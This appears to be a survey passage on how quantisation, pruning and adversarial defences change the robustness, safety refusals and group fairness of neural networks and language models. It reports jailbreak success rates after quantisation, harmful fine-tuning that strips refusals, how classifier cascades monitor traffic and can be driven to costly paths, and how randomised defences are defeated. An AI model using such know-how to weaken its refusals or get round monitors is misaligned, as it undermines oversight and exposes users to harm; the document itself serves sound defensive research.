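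Quantisation is routine for large language models. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 at four bits, small enough for a laptop. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that third parties often make the smaller copy with a single command. Developers test the original for safety, and users assume the copy behaves the same way.

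### Early reassurance and later audits

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested three leading models with five compression techniques on eight aspects of trustworthiness. A four-bit model kept the trustworthiness of its original, but a three-bit model lost much of it. Pruning did significant damage even when it removed only half the weights. Tests of ordinary performance did not reveal these losses. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) studied low-rank factorisation and identified which layers contribute most to trust-related behaviour, so that engineers can compress them more cautiously.

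Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found larger losses at four bits. They gave two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark. Before quantisation, the models complied with 0.3% and 9.2% of them, respectively. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama after quantisation with harmless data. The last column shows results for a repair method they proposed.

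| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

Most of the damage at four bits was already present at eight bits, where rounding errors are tiny. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA fine-tune the model while quantising it, and even slight fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning therefore probably caused much of the harm at eight and four bits, with rounding adding more below that. When the fine-tuning data included harmful examples, these three methods produced four-bit Llama models with attack success rates of 71% to 85%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, barely changed.

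AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so the results in its column need another explanation. In their most careful comparison, Chen and colleagues tested the original Llama and the four-bit AWQ copy under the same six settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The original complied with 18% to 30% of requests and the copy with 30% to 42%, an increase of 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points at matching settings. Their main comparison makes the increase look much larger because it sets AWQ's 42.4% against the 0.3% they measured for the original under default settings.

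### Good text, fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a compressed model that still writes well can be assumed to have kept its safety. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, from six models of up to about seven billion weights. The compressed copies used either GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, at seven levels of precision, or AWQ or GPTQ at four bits. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its text quality fell by no more than two points while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten. Nine copies met that definition, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows some of them, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text.

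| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

An eight-point jump in quality is odd for a compressed copy, which can only lose information, and suggests that the replies had changed a great deal. A quality check would still have approved these copies. Across the matrix, every pair of quality and safety measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

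The format mattered more than the number of bits. GGUF copies at four bits or more changed the judged refusal rate by less than three points, whereas AWQ copies changed it by up to 57 points and GPTQ copies by up to 51. However, one of the six copies in Q4_K_M, a popular four-bit GGUF format, failed the full safety check. Two language models judged the refusals and agreed on 89.9% of the 11,470 replies, but no person checked their labels.

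Kadadekar also built a warning signal that takes little compute. Copies that refuse less often than the original tend to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways, so the signal measures how far those openings drift from the original's. It flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous copies for direct safety testing and cleared 23 of the other 35. But Kadadekar tuned it on these same copies, so it may do worse on new ones.

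### Why audits disagree

Kaya asked whether refusals change because of the particular rounding error or because any disturbance of that size would change them. The study used three chat models of three to four billion weights. If W is a table of weights and E the rounding error that four-bit quantisation adds to it, each test model had the weights

W + a·E

With a = 1, the model is the ordinary four-bit copy. With a = −1, each rounding error is reversed, so a weight that rounding moves from 0.137 to 0.140 becomes 0.134 instead. Other test models had errors of the same size in a random pattern.

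Two settings produced significant changes. One tested whether Qwen2.5-3B would continue a harmful reply that had already begun. The other tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts not used in earlier tests. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, compared with the original.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
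|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4 bits, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image of the 4-bit error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors of the same size (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GGUF, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Four-bit rounding had opposite effects on the two models. Reversing the rounding error reversed the sign of each change, though neither reversed change was significant on its own. Random errors moved the models by several points in either direction but averaged out, so the direction of the change depends on the particular pattern of rounding. Human labels put Qwen's change at 19.4 points, well above the judge's figure, but with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting.

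As Llama's compliance dropped, the four-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It had become more likely to refuse that style of writing, without getting better at recognising harm. Half the rounding error cut compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed how well the model predicted text, so a standard check of prediction quality could miss the change.

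This helps to explain why audits conflict even over the same model. With AWQ, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell 23 points in Kadadekar's audit but showed no significant change in Kaya's. The two studies used different prompts and very likely had different rounding errors. Examining the models' internal activations didn't settle the matter either. Researchers have found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in these activations, but the activations of copies whose behaviour stayed the same had also shifted along it.

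Kaya also found that eight-bit copies changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts without changing the overall rate. Counting changed answers would therefore suggest damage where there is none. It is better to compare each copy's overall rate with its original's. Kaya advises using eight bits where memory allows.

### Repairing a quantised model

Q-resafe, the last column of the first table, restores refusals by teaching the copy to imitate its original:

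1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantised copy.
2. Label the original's answer as preferred and the copy's as rejected.
3. Score each weight by its size multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with it, and select the highest-scoring share.
4. Train the copy towards the preferred answers, changing only the selected weights and rounding the changes to the same low precision.
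5. Select the weights again at regular intervals, because the important ones change during training.

Because of the second step, nobody has to write or rank answers. On a four-bit Llama, changing 60% of the weights lowered the success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours on one GPU. Changing all of them lowered it to 1.6% in 2.1 hours, and changing 20% lowered it only to 13.9%. Training a QLoRA copy with the same preference method, but without selecting weights, reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe and took 3.8 hours, so selecting weights mainly saves time.

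The adjustment is larger than the term "low-rank" suggests. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, its two matrices of rank 2,048 hold 2,048 × 8,192 numbers, as many as the layer itself. The version for AWQ involves no training and keeps the selected weights at 16 bits. If it selected the usual 60% of weights, the "four-bit" model would average 11.2 bits per weight. Chen and colleagues mostly tested the repair by giving the model harmful requests directly, and it has not yet been tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

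### Training a few numbers instead of billions

Adversarial training is harder for text than for images, because finding the worst prompt means searching through many combinations of tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids this search by perturbing the model's internal representations of the tokens, which can vary smoothly like pixels, and training the model to answer correctly despite the perturbation. With eight steps of PGD, the attack still takes about two-thirds of the computation.

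He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, cut both parts of the cost. For the defence, they freeze the whole model and train one small correction to the internal representation h of each of the last tokens:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R defines 64 directions in h. The correction replaces the part of h in those directions (Rh) with a learned value (Wh + b) and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers, so R and W have 64 × 4,096 entries each and b has 64, for a total of 524,352 trainable parameters, or about 0.0066% of the model. Correcting only the last token fails because attention carries the perturbation over from earlier tokens.

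For the attack, they run PGD on a pruned copy of the model and apply the resulting perturbation to the full one. They remove a quarter of the units in the blocks that hold about two-thirds of the weights, keeping the units with the largest product of activation and gradient. On Pythia-1.4B, training with this copy left a 33% attack success rate, compared with 95% when the copy was pruned at random. Removing half the units instead of a quarter raised the rate to 89%. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that adversarial images stopped transferring from very sparse networks.

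The main test used classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows success rates under a gradient-based attack and the number of operations per training step.

| Model | Success after LAT | Success after the cheaper method | Operations per step, LAT (trillions) | Operations per step, cheaper method (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 15% | 167.0 | 139.8 |
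| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 66.4 | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 28.6 | 19.6 |

Each step took 12.7% to 31.8% less time and used 56.6% to 73.8% less peak GPU memory. The number of trainable parameters fell about ten-thousandfold, but computation fell by only 29.6% on average because every step still runs the full model. Another baseline trained under 1% of the parameters yet used more operations than LAT. The memory saving is probably more useful than the saving in computation, since it determines whether the training fits on a given GPU.

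The loss of robustness varies by task. On spam detection with Pythia-1.4B, the method that needs less compute let through 8% of attacks and LAT let through 29%. On a task with very short inputs, the figures were 52% and 88%. Each test attacked only 100 examples, and He and colleagues have not tried the method on models that write open-ended answers, the kind that jailbreaks target.

### Screening the traffic

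A developer that hosts its own model can protect it with separate models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. Developers write a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden topics, have a language model generate examples of each, and train one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. The reply classifier scores each token as it is generated and can stop a reply before it is finished.

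*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported strong protection and moderate increases in computation and refusals, but for different versions of the system. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a prototype for a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions, and found none. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 real conversations tested. It refused harmless chemistry questions more often than average. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

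Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost by running the expensive classifier less often. Their comparison covers four systems.

| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
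| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the third system, a small classifier that uses a third as much compute as the larger one reads everything and passes about 10% on to it, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already calculated. For a 27-billion-weight model, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-weight classifier. The probe's compute is negligible and it passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total drops to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43.

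The previous generation added about 23.7%, while the newest system adds less than 1%. This agrees with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% of compute, quoted in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. The same paper reports that OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower safety model reads, and that OpenAI's monitoring of agents that use tools takes significant compute.

In the robustness column, the last three systems had two, five and one serious vulnerabilities, too few to rank them. The previous generation had thirteen, which suggests a real improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own measurements the previous generation had a rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. At 0.05%, a service that handles 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

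A cascade also saves money only while most traffic looks harmless. An attacker who sends only suspicious messages makes the larger classifier run every time, at about 18 times the average cost per message. Token pruning in vision transformers has the same weakness, although in a cascade the extra computation goes into checking the attacker's messages.

### Does the attacker's bill grow with the model?

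*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many arithmetic operations a jailbreak takes, counting each forward pass as 2 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens). It compares a gradient-based attack that needs the model's weights, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, and one that uses ready-made templates. The table gives the average operations per prompt, in trillions, at which each attack first succeeded on half the requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

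| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The gradient-based attack used 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. The largest model has 14 times as many weights, so each pass takes about 14 times as much compute, and only the remaining factor of about 1.4 can reflect greater resistance. The template attack used 2.8 times as much compute on the largest model, but that ratio understates the effect of size because each attempt also runs a judge model, which uses the same compute whatever the target model's size.

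These computations use too little energy to deter anyone. At an optimistic 10¹² operations per joule, 400 trillion operations use as much energy as a 10-watt bulb does in 40 seconds. Hardware a hundred times less efficient would use about 0.01 kilowatt-hours.

More safety training did not reliably make models harder to attack either. Of four versions of Tulu 3, an eight-billion-weight model, the one trained only on example answers resisted the template attack best, with the attack succeeding 50% of the time. After two further stages of training, it succeeded 90% of the time. A version of Qwen3-4B trained specifically for safety was less vulnerable than the ordinary version to the rewriting attack (75% success instead of 98%) but more vulnerable to the gradient-based attack (67% instead of 36%).

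Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared the compute used for attack and defence by adversarially training models of several sizes and attacking them with increasing amounts of compute. When both sides doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often. This advantage for the attacker shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that a large enough adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. If the trend holds, attackers will keep their largest advantage against small models, such as those that fit on a phone.

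## What flexibility does a defended or compressed model lose?

Defended and compressed models lose flexibility mostly in their robustness, and tests on clean inputs rarely reveal the loss. Fine-tuning can erase robustness that took a long time to train, a compressed model's weaknesses carry over to new tasks, and adversarial training protects poorly against perturbations larger than those used in training. Some newer methods let an owner adjust the balance between accuracy, robustness and speed in a single trained model, but their designers tested them mainly against weak attacks.

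"Flexibility" here covers four things that an owner may want from a model after training it.

| What the owner wants | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| To retrain the model on new data | Clean and robust accuracy after the same fine-tuning effort that the original model gets |
| To reuse it for a new task | Clean and robust accuracy on that task |
| To change the balance between accuracy, robustness and speed | Number of training runs needed for each balance |
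| To withstand attacks that nobody planned for | The robustness curve over a range of ε, and accuracy under other norms |

A fair comparison of how well the original and defended networks learn has to include tuning the training settings for each. A defended network may need a much smaller learning rate than the original, so someone who reuses the original's settings could wrongly conclude that the defended network cannot learn.

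### Retraining a saturated network

Gradient inhibition weakens an attack by shrinking the error signal, and training depends on the same signal. For a last-layer weight that connects hidden unit i to class j, the gradient is

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = (pⱼ − yⱼ) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the unit's output and the part in brackets is the error signal. The gradients of earlier layers contain the same factor. What follows is a derivation from this formula, not an experimental result.

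Suppose an image of a 7 produces a logit gap of 20, which makes the error signal about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With a unit output of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.15 should change by about 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.15 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the change rounds to zero and the weight stays the same.

For misclassified images, by contrast, the error signal is close to 1, and the enlarged weights amplify it as it passes back to the earlier layers. Fine-tuning therefore learns almost nothing from correctly classified images and takes very large steps on misclassified ones.

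Adversarial fine-tuning can also fail because it has to attack the network to generate its training examples. If the input gradient has rounded to zero, FGSM returns the clean image, and the owner unknowingly fine-tunes on clean images. Clean fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness of Thorsteinsson and colleagues' adversarially trained networks.

The owner can get around gradient inhibition as an attacker would, by dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax. The owner can also subtract τ from the weights, retrain, and add it back. A new task usually requires replacing the last layer anyway, which is the inhibited one. Because the inhibition is so easy to undo, a well-informed owner loses little flexibility, and a well-informed attacker needs little effort to bypass it.

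Scaling the gradients instead of the logits is a riskier remedy. If training scales every gradient to a fixed length, an already very confident network still gets full-sized updates, which can enlarge its logits further. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports this kind of failure in a language model trained to classify film reviews. Adversarial training with gradient normalisation made the model appear robust, but this robustness shrank when the attacker rescaled the logits. Rescaling did not reduce accuracy under attack when the model was trained without normalisation.

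### Shared weights and fixed masks

Weight hashing restricts retraining in a different way, because connections share stored values. At a compression rate of 1/8, the digit reader's last layer has 640 stored values for 5,120 connections, so each value serves eight connections on average. If the owner adds an eleventh class, such as a letter, its 512 new connections hash into the same 640 values, and teaching the network the letter changes weights it uses for the digits. Storing 512 separate values for the letter would avoid this but increase the layer's storage by 80%.

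Pruning usually leaves a fixed mask that holds the removed weights at zero during fine-tuning. If 99% of the same layer's weights are removed, the remaining 51 connect to at most 51 of the 512 hidden units. The other 461 or more cannot affect the answer, however long the owner retrains. After unstructured pruning, the owner can lift the mask, but this gives up some of the memory saving. Structured pruning deletes the units along with the weights that feed them, so the owner needs either a copy of the original model or enough data to train new units.

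Barsbey and colleagues found that fine-tuning after pruning erodes robustness faster than accuracy, even when it uses adversarial examples. Thorsteinsson and colleagues had more success with adversarial fine-tuning, but their original network was weakly trained, which made it easier to match.

### Moving a model to a new task

Engineers often reuse a network by keeping every layer except the last (the encoder) and training a new last layer for the new task. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks reused this way were often more accurate than ordinary ones on clean images from other tasks, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

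Robustness itself transfers less well. *ATAC* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 13 datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet gave CLIP very little robustness to PGD attacks on most of them. The paper proposes a rival defence that works at prediction time, so its designers had no particular reason to make adversarial fine-tuning look good.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also depends on how much of the network the owner retrains. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) plotted Pareto fronts of the two on five new tasks. Updating every weight made robustness unstable, while training only the last layer let the network adapt too little. Strategies between these extremes gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness. The trade-off was mildest on CIFAR-10, where robustness stayed fairly stable while accuracy gained its last two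 percentage points.

Barsbey and colleagues tested whether a weakness caused by compression carries over to a new task. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100 with increasingly strong penalties on whole filters, froze the encoders, and trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the encoder, the lower its robust accuracy on the new task. A frozen encoder amplifies a perturbation before it reaches the new layer. The new layer can ignore the sensitive directions, but it then loses any useful information they carry.

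They also fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with the same kind of penalty, then had it classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. Again, stronger penalties meant lower robustness. Many products build on the same few encoders, so one company's compressed copy could make all of them less robust. Applying the penalty only during fine-tuning also reduced robustness. When they fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet transformer on CIFAR-10 this way, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.3% and robust accuracy from 38.3% to 12.3%.

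### One model with a dial

Adversarial training usually fixes the balance between accuracy and robustness in advance. The program minimises

(1 − λ) · L_clean + λ · L_adv

where the two losses are those on clean and adversarial images. An owner who wants a different λ has to train again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, made λ an input to the network instead. For every training image, the program picks λ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, uses it in the loss, and passes it to small side networks. These convert λ into a multiplier γ and an offset β for each channel h, the output of one filter:

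h → γ(λ) · h + β(λ)

After training, the owner can choose any λ between 0 and 1. At values not used in training, the model worked about as well as networks trained specifically for those values.

The method failed at first because batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each channel using averages from training, mixed the statistics of clean and adversarial images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 left robust accuracy at about 62% and clean accuracy below 94%, so λ did not control the trade-off between them. Keeping separate averages for λ = 0 and for all other values solved this. One network could then move from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy.

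A second version also lets the owner use only half or three-quarters of the channels. Covering six values of λ at each of three widths would otherwise take 18 training runs. The single run needs about a fifth of their computation, counted in passes through the network, rather than an eighteenth, because each training step has to attack and update the network at all three widths. The team dropped a quarter-width version because its robust accuracy was too low to be meaningful.

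In *SOLAR*, Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave each network width its own last layer, because widths that share one interfere with each other. Robust accuracy rose by up to 9.01 percentage points on SVHN and 7.71 on CIFAR-10. The smallest SVHN network, at 387 kilobytes, gained only 1.57 points and reached 53.08%. They reported the best of several runs, so small gains may be partly due to chance.

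Wang and colleagues tested their dial with PGD and variants of FGSM, and the *SOLAR* figures come from seven-step PGD. AutoAttack would probably lower both sets of results, as it lowered most of the pruning results. The dial also gives attackers a new opening. If a device lowers λ when it seems to be in a safe place, or narrows the network when its battery is low, an attacker can wait for that moment or try to cause it. The owner should therefore judge such a model by its weakest setting in use.

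Some defences for language models also have adjustable strength. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes small trained add-ons whose strength a provider can change during a conversation, for instance after something suspicious, without retraining the model. Raising the strength blocked more attacks but also more harmless requests. Against attacks spread over several messages, the best add-on gave a better trade-off at every strength than refusal steering, which pushes the model's activations in a fixed direction.

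### Switching precision at random

An owner can also adjust a model's precision while it is running. *Nearly Lossless Adaptive Bit Switching* (2025) describes a method that stores one model at its highest precision, such as eight bits, and rounds it to fewer bits when the device needs to save resources, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses precision switching as a defence, because adversarial examples made at one precision often fail at another. The related paper *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports the same effect. During training, the method picks a random precision from 4 to 16 bits for each batch, makes adversarial examples at that precision and updates the network. At prediction time, the device again picks a precision at random. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10.

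| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With random precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17% | 65.15% |
| AutoAttack | 47.18% | 54.56% |
| PGD on the average of all precisions, 20 steps | 51.17% | 60.14% |

The owner can save energy by narrowing the range to 4–12 or 4–8 bits, or by fixing it at 4 bits, but the model becomes less robust. Clean accuracy stayed between 81.5% and 84.7% in all these settings.

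The last row shows the adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the set of precisions but not which one the device will pick. AutoAttack did more damage although it was not designed for this defence, so the adaptive attack could evidently have been stronger.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain why averaging can fail against defences that choose at random between several networks. Suppose there are two networks, whose boundaries each lie 0.9 from the image in perpendicular directions, and the attacker may move the image a distance of 1. Moving straight towards one boundary crosses it and fools the defence half the time. Moving in the average direction, diagonally between the two, brings the image only 0.71 closer to each boundary and fools neither network.

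The paper's attack targets the networks one at a time and keeps a change if the average accuracy does not rise. Against a pair of small ResNets on CIFAR-10, the averaging attack left 61.10% robust accuracy and the paper's attack left 40.71%. A single adversarially trained network had 45.66%, so choosing between the two networks at random had reduced robustness. Restarting the averaging attack from ten random points didn't help, because it was still optimising the wrong objective.

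They did not test random precision, and versions of one network at different precisions may be more alike than two separate networks. But Fu and colleagues' defence relies on attacks transferring poorly between precisions, and averaging works badly when they do. Their 60.14% is best read as an upper limit. Repeated attempts weaken the defence further. If an image fools the network at 5 of the 13 precisions, the chance that it fails to fool it five times in a row is (8/13)⁵, or about 9%.

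### Budgets and norms outside the plan

Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular perturbation budget ε, but an attacker can use a different one. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks at different values of ε and attacked each network with 20-step PGD at every one of those values. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

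| Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Adjustable | 93.85% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Underestimating the attack does more harm than overestimating it. The network trained at 8/255 is only 3.5 points behind the best fixed one when the attack is 2/255, but the network trained at 2/255 is more than 14 points behind when the attack is 8/255. Overestimating the attack mainly reduces clean accuracy, which falls by 11 points between the first row and the fifth.

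The adjustable network in the last row takes ε as an input, much as *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* uses λ, and has 4.6% more parameters. Its row combines results from several settings of ε, each matched to the attack, so an owner cannot get 93.85% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy at once. The owner also has to guess the attacker's budget, though Hou and Liu report that the network performs well even when the setting doesn't match the attack. But it performed poorly on the harder Tiny ImageNet, where a larger version had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained only for that budget.

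Changing the norm can take an attack outside what a defence was designed for without making the attack any larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change all of them by that amount, giving a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times 8/255. Neither budget contains the other, so a model that withstands every attack in one may not withstand every attack in the other. Hou and Liu note that networks trained on several types of attack at once have to compromise between them.

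Compression does not avoid this problem. Barsbey and colleagues' theory links removing whole units to vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks, and low rank to vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks. But when they tested each kind of compressible network against the other attack, both were still less robust than the original networks.

Other attacks have no norm budget. An adversarial patch, for example, can change one small region of an image by any amount. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes training quantised networks on patches made at several precisions, so that they do not become resistant only to patches made for a single precision.

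## Who bears the errors that compression and defences introduce?

Pruning and adversarial training both tend to add errors where a network was already weakest. Much of this doesn't show up in average accuracy. Some training methods can protect the weakest classes with little loss of average robustness, but those classes stay far behind the strongest. The pattern is less regular in language models, some of which refuse certain groups or languages more often than others, and not always the ones a tester would expect.

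### Measuring an uneven loss

A group can be a class, such as cats, or a set of people, such as older men in a collection of portraits. A tester can measure each group's accuracy on clean images and its robust accuracy under a stated attack. Suppose someone compresses a network and tests it on 900 images from a large group and 100 from a small one.

| | Original | Compressed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
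| Large group | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Small group | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| All 1,000 images | 94.5% | 93.5% | −1 |
| Gap between the groups | 5 points | 15 points | +10 |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but the small group's error rate doubled. Worst-group accuracy (here 80%) is the accuracy for the group the network serves worst, and the gap shows how unequal the groups are. The change column shows the effect of compression. *Balancing Act* (2023) uses this last kind of measure. By that measure, pruning is even-handed if every group loses about the same accuracy, even if the groups started out unequal.

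The accuracy gap is misleading on its own. If compression had cut both groups to 80%, the gap would have disappeared, but 135 more people would have got a wrong answer. Accuracy figures for small groups are also noisy. With 100 images, chance alone can easily move a measured accuracy of 80% by four points, and when many small groups are compared, the lowest measured accuracy will usually be below that group's true accuracy.

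### What pruned networks get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each compression level to separate the effect of compression from random variation between training runs. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they tested whether compression changed the class's accuracy by a different amount than it changed overall accuracy.

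| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 |

The 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The figures for 16-bit numbers and 30% pruning are therefore close to what chance would produce, but those for heavier pruning are far too large to be chance. Some of the flagged classes gained relative to the average, but the others lost much more on average than these gained, so a few classes accounted for the small change in the overall figure.

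Eight-bit rounding did less harm than pruning. Even 70% pruning, which saves roughly the same storage, shifted three times as many classes.

Hooker and colleagues also identified the images whose most common predicted label differed between the original and the pruned networks. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of ImageNet's test images. The original networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. The 85 people who inspected a sample judged that 59% of these images showed several objects that might each deserve the label, compared with 40% of other images. They also judged that in 20% the official label was wrong or the image didn't contain enough information to support it, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the accuracy lost to pruning is therefore on images that have no clearly correct label.

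That excuse doesn't apply to groups of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The pruned error rates below are calculated by applying the relative increases reported in the paper to the original error rates.

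| Error | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a non-blond person blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Misses a blond person | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

The paper stresses the first row, where the error rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, or about half a percentage point for men and a quarter of a point for women. In the second row, the rate at which the network missed blond people rose more for women (40%) than for men (8%). Total errors grew by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age is clearer, with errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. The largest disparity in the table existed before pruning, when the network already missed nearly two-thirds of blond men.

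Compression doesn't always make such gaps worse. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) describes a study of facial-expression recognition by Stoychev and Gunes, who found no consistent harm by gender, race or age and effects that varied by compression method.

### Why pruning harms groups unequally

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, traced the unequal harm to two properties of each group. Pruning moves the network's weights a certain distance d from where training left them. The rise in group a's average loss, R(a), then has an upper limit:

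R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · d + ½ · λₐ · d² + smaller terms

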